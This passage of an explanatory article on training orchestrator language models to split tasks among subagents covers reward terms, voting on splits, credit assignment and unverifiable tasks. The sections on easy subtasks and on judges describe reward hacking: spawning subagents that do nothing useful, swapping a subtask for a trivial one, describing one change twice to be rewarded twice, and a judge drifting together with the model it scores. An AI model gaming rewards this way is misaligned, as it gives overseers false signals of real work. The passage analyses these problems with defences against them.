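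Parallel work is a further goal, because it can save time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its open-weights model Kimi K2.5 to direct copies of itself, using a reward with three terms. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that the main term rewards the task's result, while the other two reward parallel work and finished subtasks. The weights of those two terms shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

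Running more agents in parallel doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 kept the most agents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time compared with doing the same work sequentially.

It is also unclear how much a good orchestrator helps when a single agent is strong. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested recent OpenAI models on building whole software projects. On randomly chosen tasks, parallel subagents raised the score slightly but cost several times as much. A single agent could get part of this gain by checking its own work or starting again with a fresh context. But when both setups worked for longer at equal cost, the subagents eventually scored higher, unless their code broke.

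### Voting on a split before trying it

Meyerson and colleagues, whose MAKER system solved the million-move puzzle, also tried choosing decompositions by vote. In a small trial, gpt-4.1-mini had to multiply numbers of five or six digits. One group of agents proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the answers. Other agents voted until one proposal had k votes. The system then split each simpler problem the same way, down to a fixed depth. Agents also voted on the solutions and the recombined answers.

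As k increased, accuracy rose to 100% on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones, well above a single call to the same model. But this takes many calls. Splitting a problem in two over five levels can create 32 small problems, with 31 splits above them and 31 recombinations. At k = 3, the system generates five candidates and collects at least three votes for each of these 94 operations, which makes at least 752 calls for one multiplication. The trial didn't show how a single agent would do with the same number of calls.

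The agents also voted on how good each split looked before anyone had tried it. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people who guessed which split would help did no better than chance, and adding more votes like theirs wouldn't improve the choice. Models did better after seeing examples of actual repairs, so voters might need to see such examples too.

Multiplication has a standard method that probably appears many times in the model's training data. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how the system would handle a problem with an unknown number of steps of different kinds. They also don't know whether some important tasks can't be split into easy enough steps, or can be, but only with a split that would take too much computation to find.

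### Which decision deserves the credit

A single reward for the final result doesn't show whether a failure came from the split or from a solver. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives the example of a decomposition that succeeds when several models work together on a difficult subtask but fails when one model works on it alone.

This can teach an orchestrator the wrong split. Suppose a fine split succeeds 90% of the time with well-chosen workers and 30% with badly chosen ones, while a coarse split succeeds 60% and 50% of the time. If the orchestrator chooses workers badly four times out of five early in training, the fine split succeeds 42% of the time and the coarse one 52%, so training favors the coarse split. By the time the orchestrator has learned to choose workers well, it may rarely try the fine split.

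*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* handles this by keeping the decomposition fixed while the planner chooses how to carry out each subtask, so each decision can get its own credit. Zenkner and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the solver. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the orchestrator and its subagents together and divides the credit by how much each subagent's report contributed. Sharing the reward equally would give a subagent that did almost nothing as much credit as the one that found the answer.

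A correct answer doesn't prove that the split was good either. A poor plan that works 30% of the time will still supply successful examples if researchers run it often enough. *DynaFlow* (2026) first trained an orchestrator on examples with correct answers, but the orchestrator still passed information badly between agents and sometimes steered them towards wrong answers. The second round therefore used examples that a language model had also judged to be well organised.

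### Subtasks that are easy to pass

Rewarding a model for completed subtasks encourages it to choose easy ones. In the price task, a decomposer could replace "find the price with tax" with "confirm that the page contains a number". Nearly every solver would pass, but the median would be no more reliable.

The survey of orchestrator training describes the same problem with rewards for parallel work, which an orchestrator can collect by starting subagents that do nothing useful. Kimi K2.5's reward for finished subtasks is partly a defence against this, as is a measure of how much the parallel work shortens the longest chain of steps. Rewarding finished subtasks could encourage trivial ones, which is a good reason to phase that reward out during training.

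Explorer-Zero's exploring model also gets a higher reward for each subtask it records. To keep the model from padding tasks with extra subtasks, the software discards tasks that contain redundant ones. But it counts two subtasks as redundant only if they record the same change in the environment and their descriptions share most of their words. A model could describe one change in two very different ways and be rewarded twice. Liu and colleagues found no sign of widespread padding. With subtask rewards, a larger share of the exploring model's actions contributed to the final task.

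The solver's reward is also flawed, because a solver that completes every recorded subtask but ends in the wrong final state earns 1, the same as one that succeeds. This can happen because a subtask still counts even if the solver later undoes it. Capping the reward for a failed task at, say, 0.9 would preserve the incentive to succeed.

Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. According to the survey, if the judge comes from the same family as the model being trained, the two can drift together until the judge's scores carry no information.

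### When nobody can check the final result

The successful training experiments all measured results against something reliable, such as a known program, a set of software tests or a recorded state of the environment. A research report or a safety assessment has nothing comparable. Iterated amplification was meant for such tasks, but it relies on an expert who already divides and recombines them well. The planner that Mai and colleagues proposed would also need a way to check final results, and it is not known whether the planner would learn to exploit that check.

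One way round this is to train a decomposer on tasks that people can check and then use it on tasks they can't. The evidence that the skill carries over is mixed. Zenkner and colleagues tried their Lambdabeam decomposer on 129 list puzzles that other researchers had designed to study how people learn rules. It solved 42.3% of them without further training, while the decomposer trained only by imitation solved 33.0%. LAGO's trained planner seemed to help a little with software but made no difference on web research, where the system answered 32% of questions correctly before and after training.
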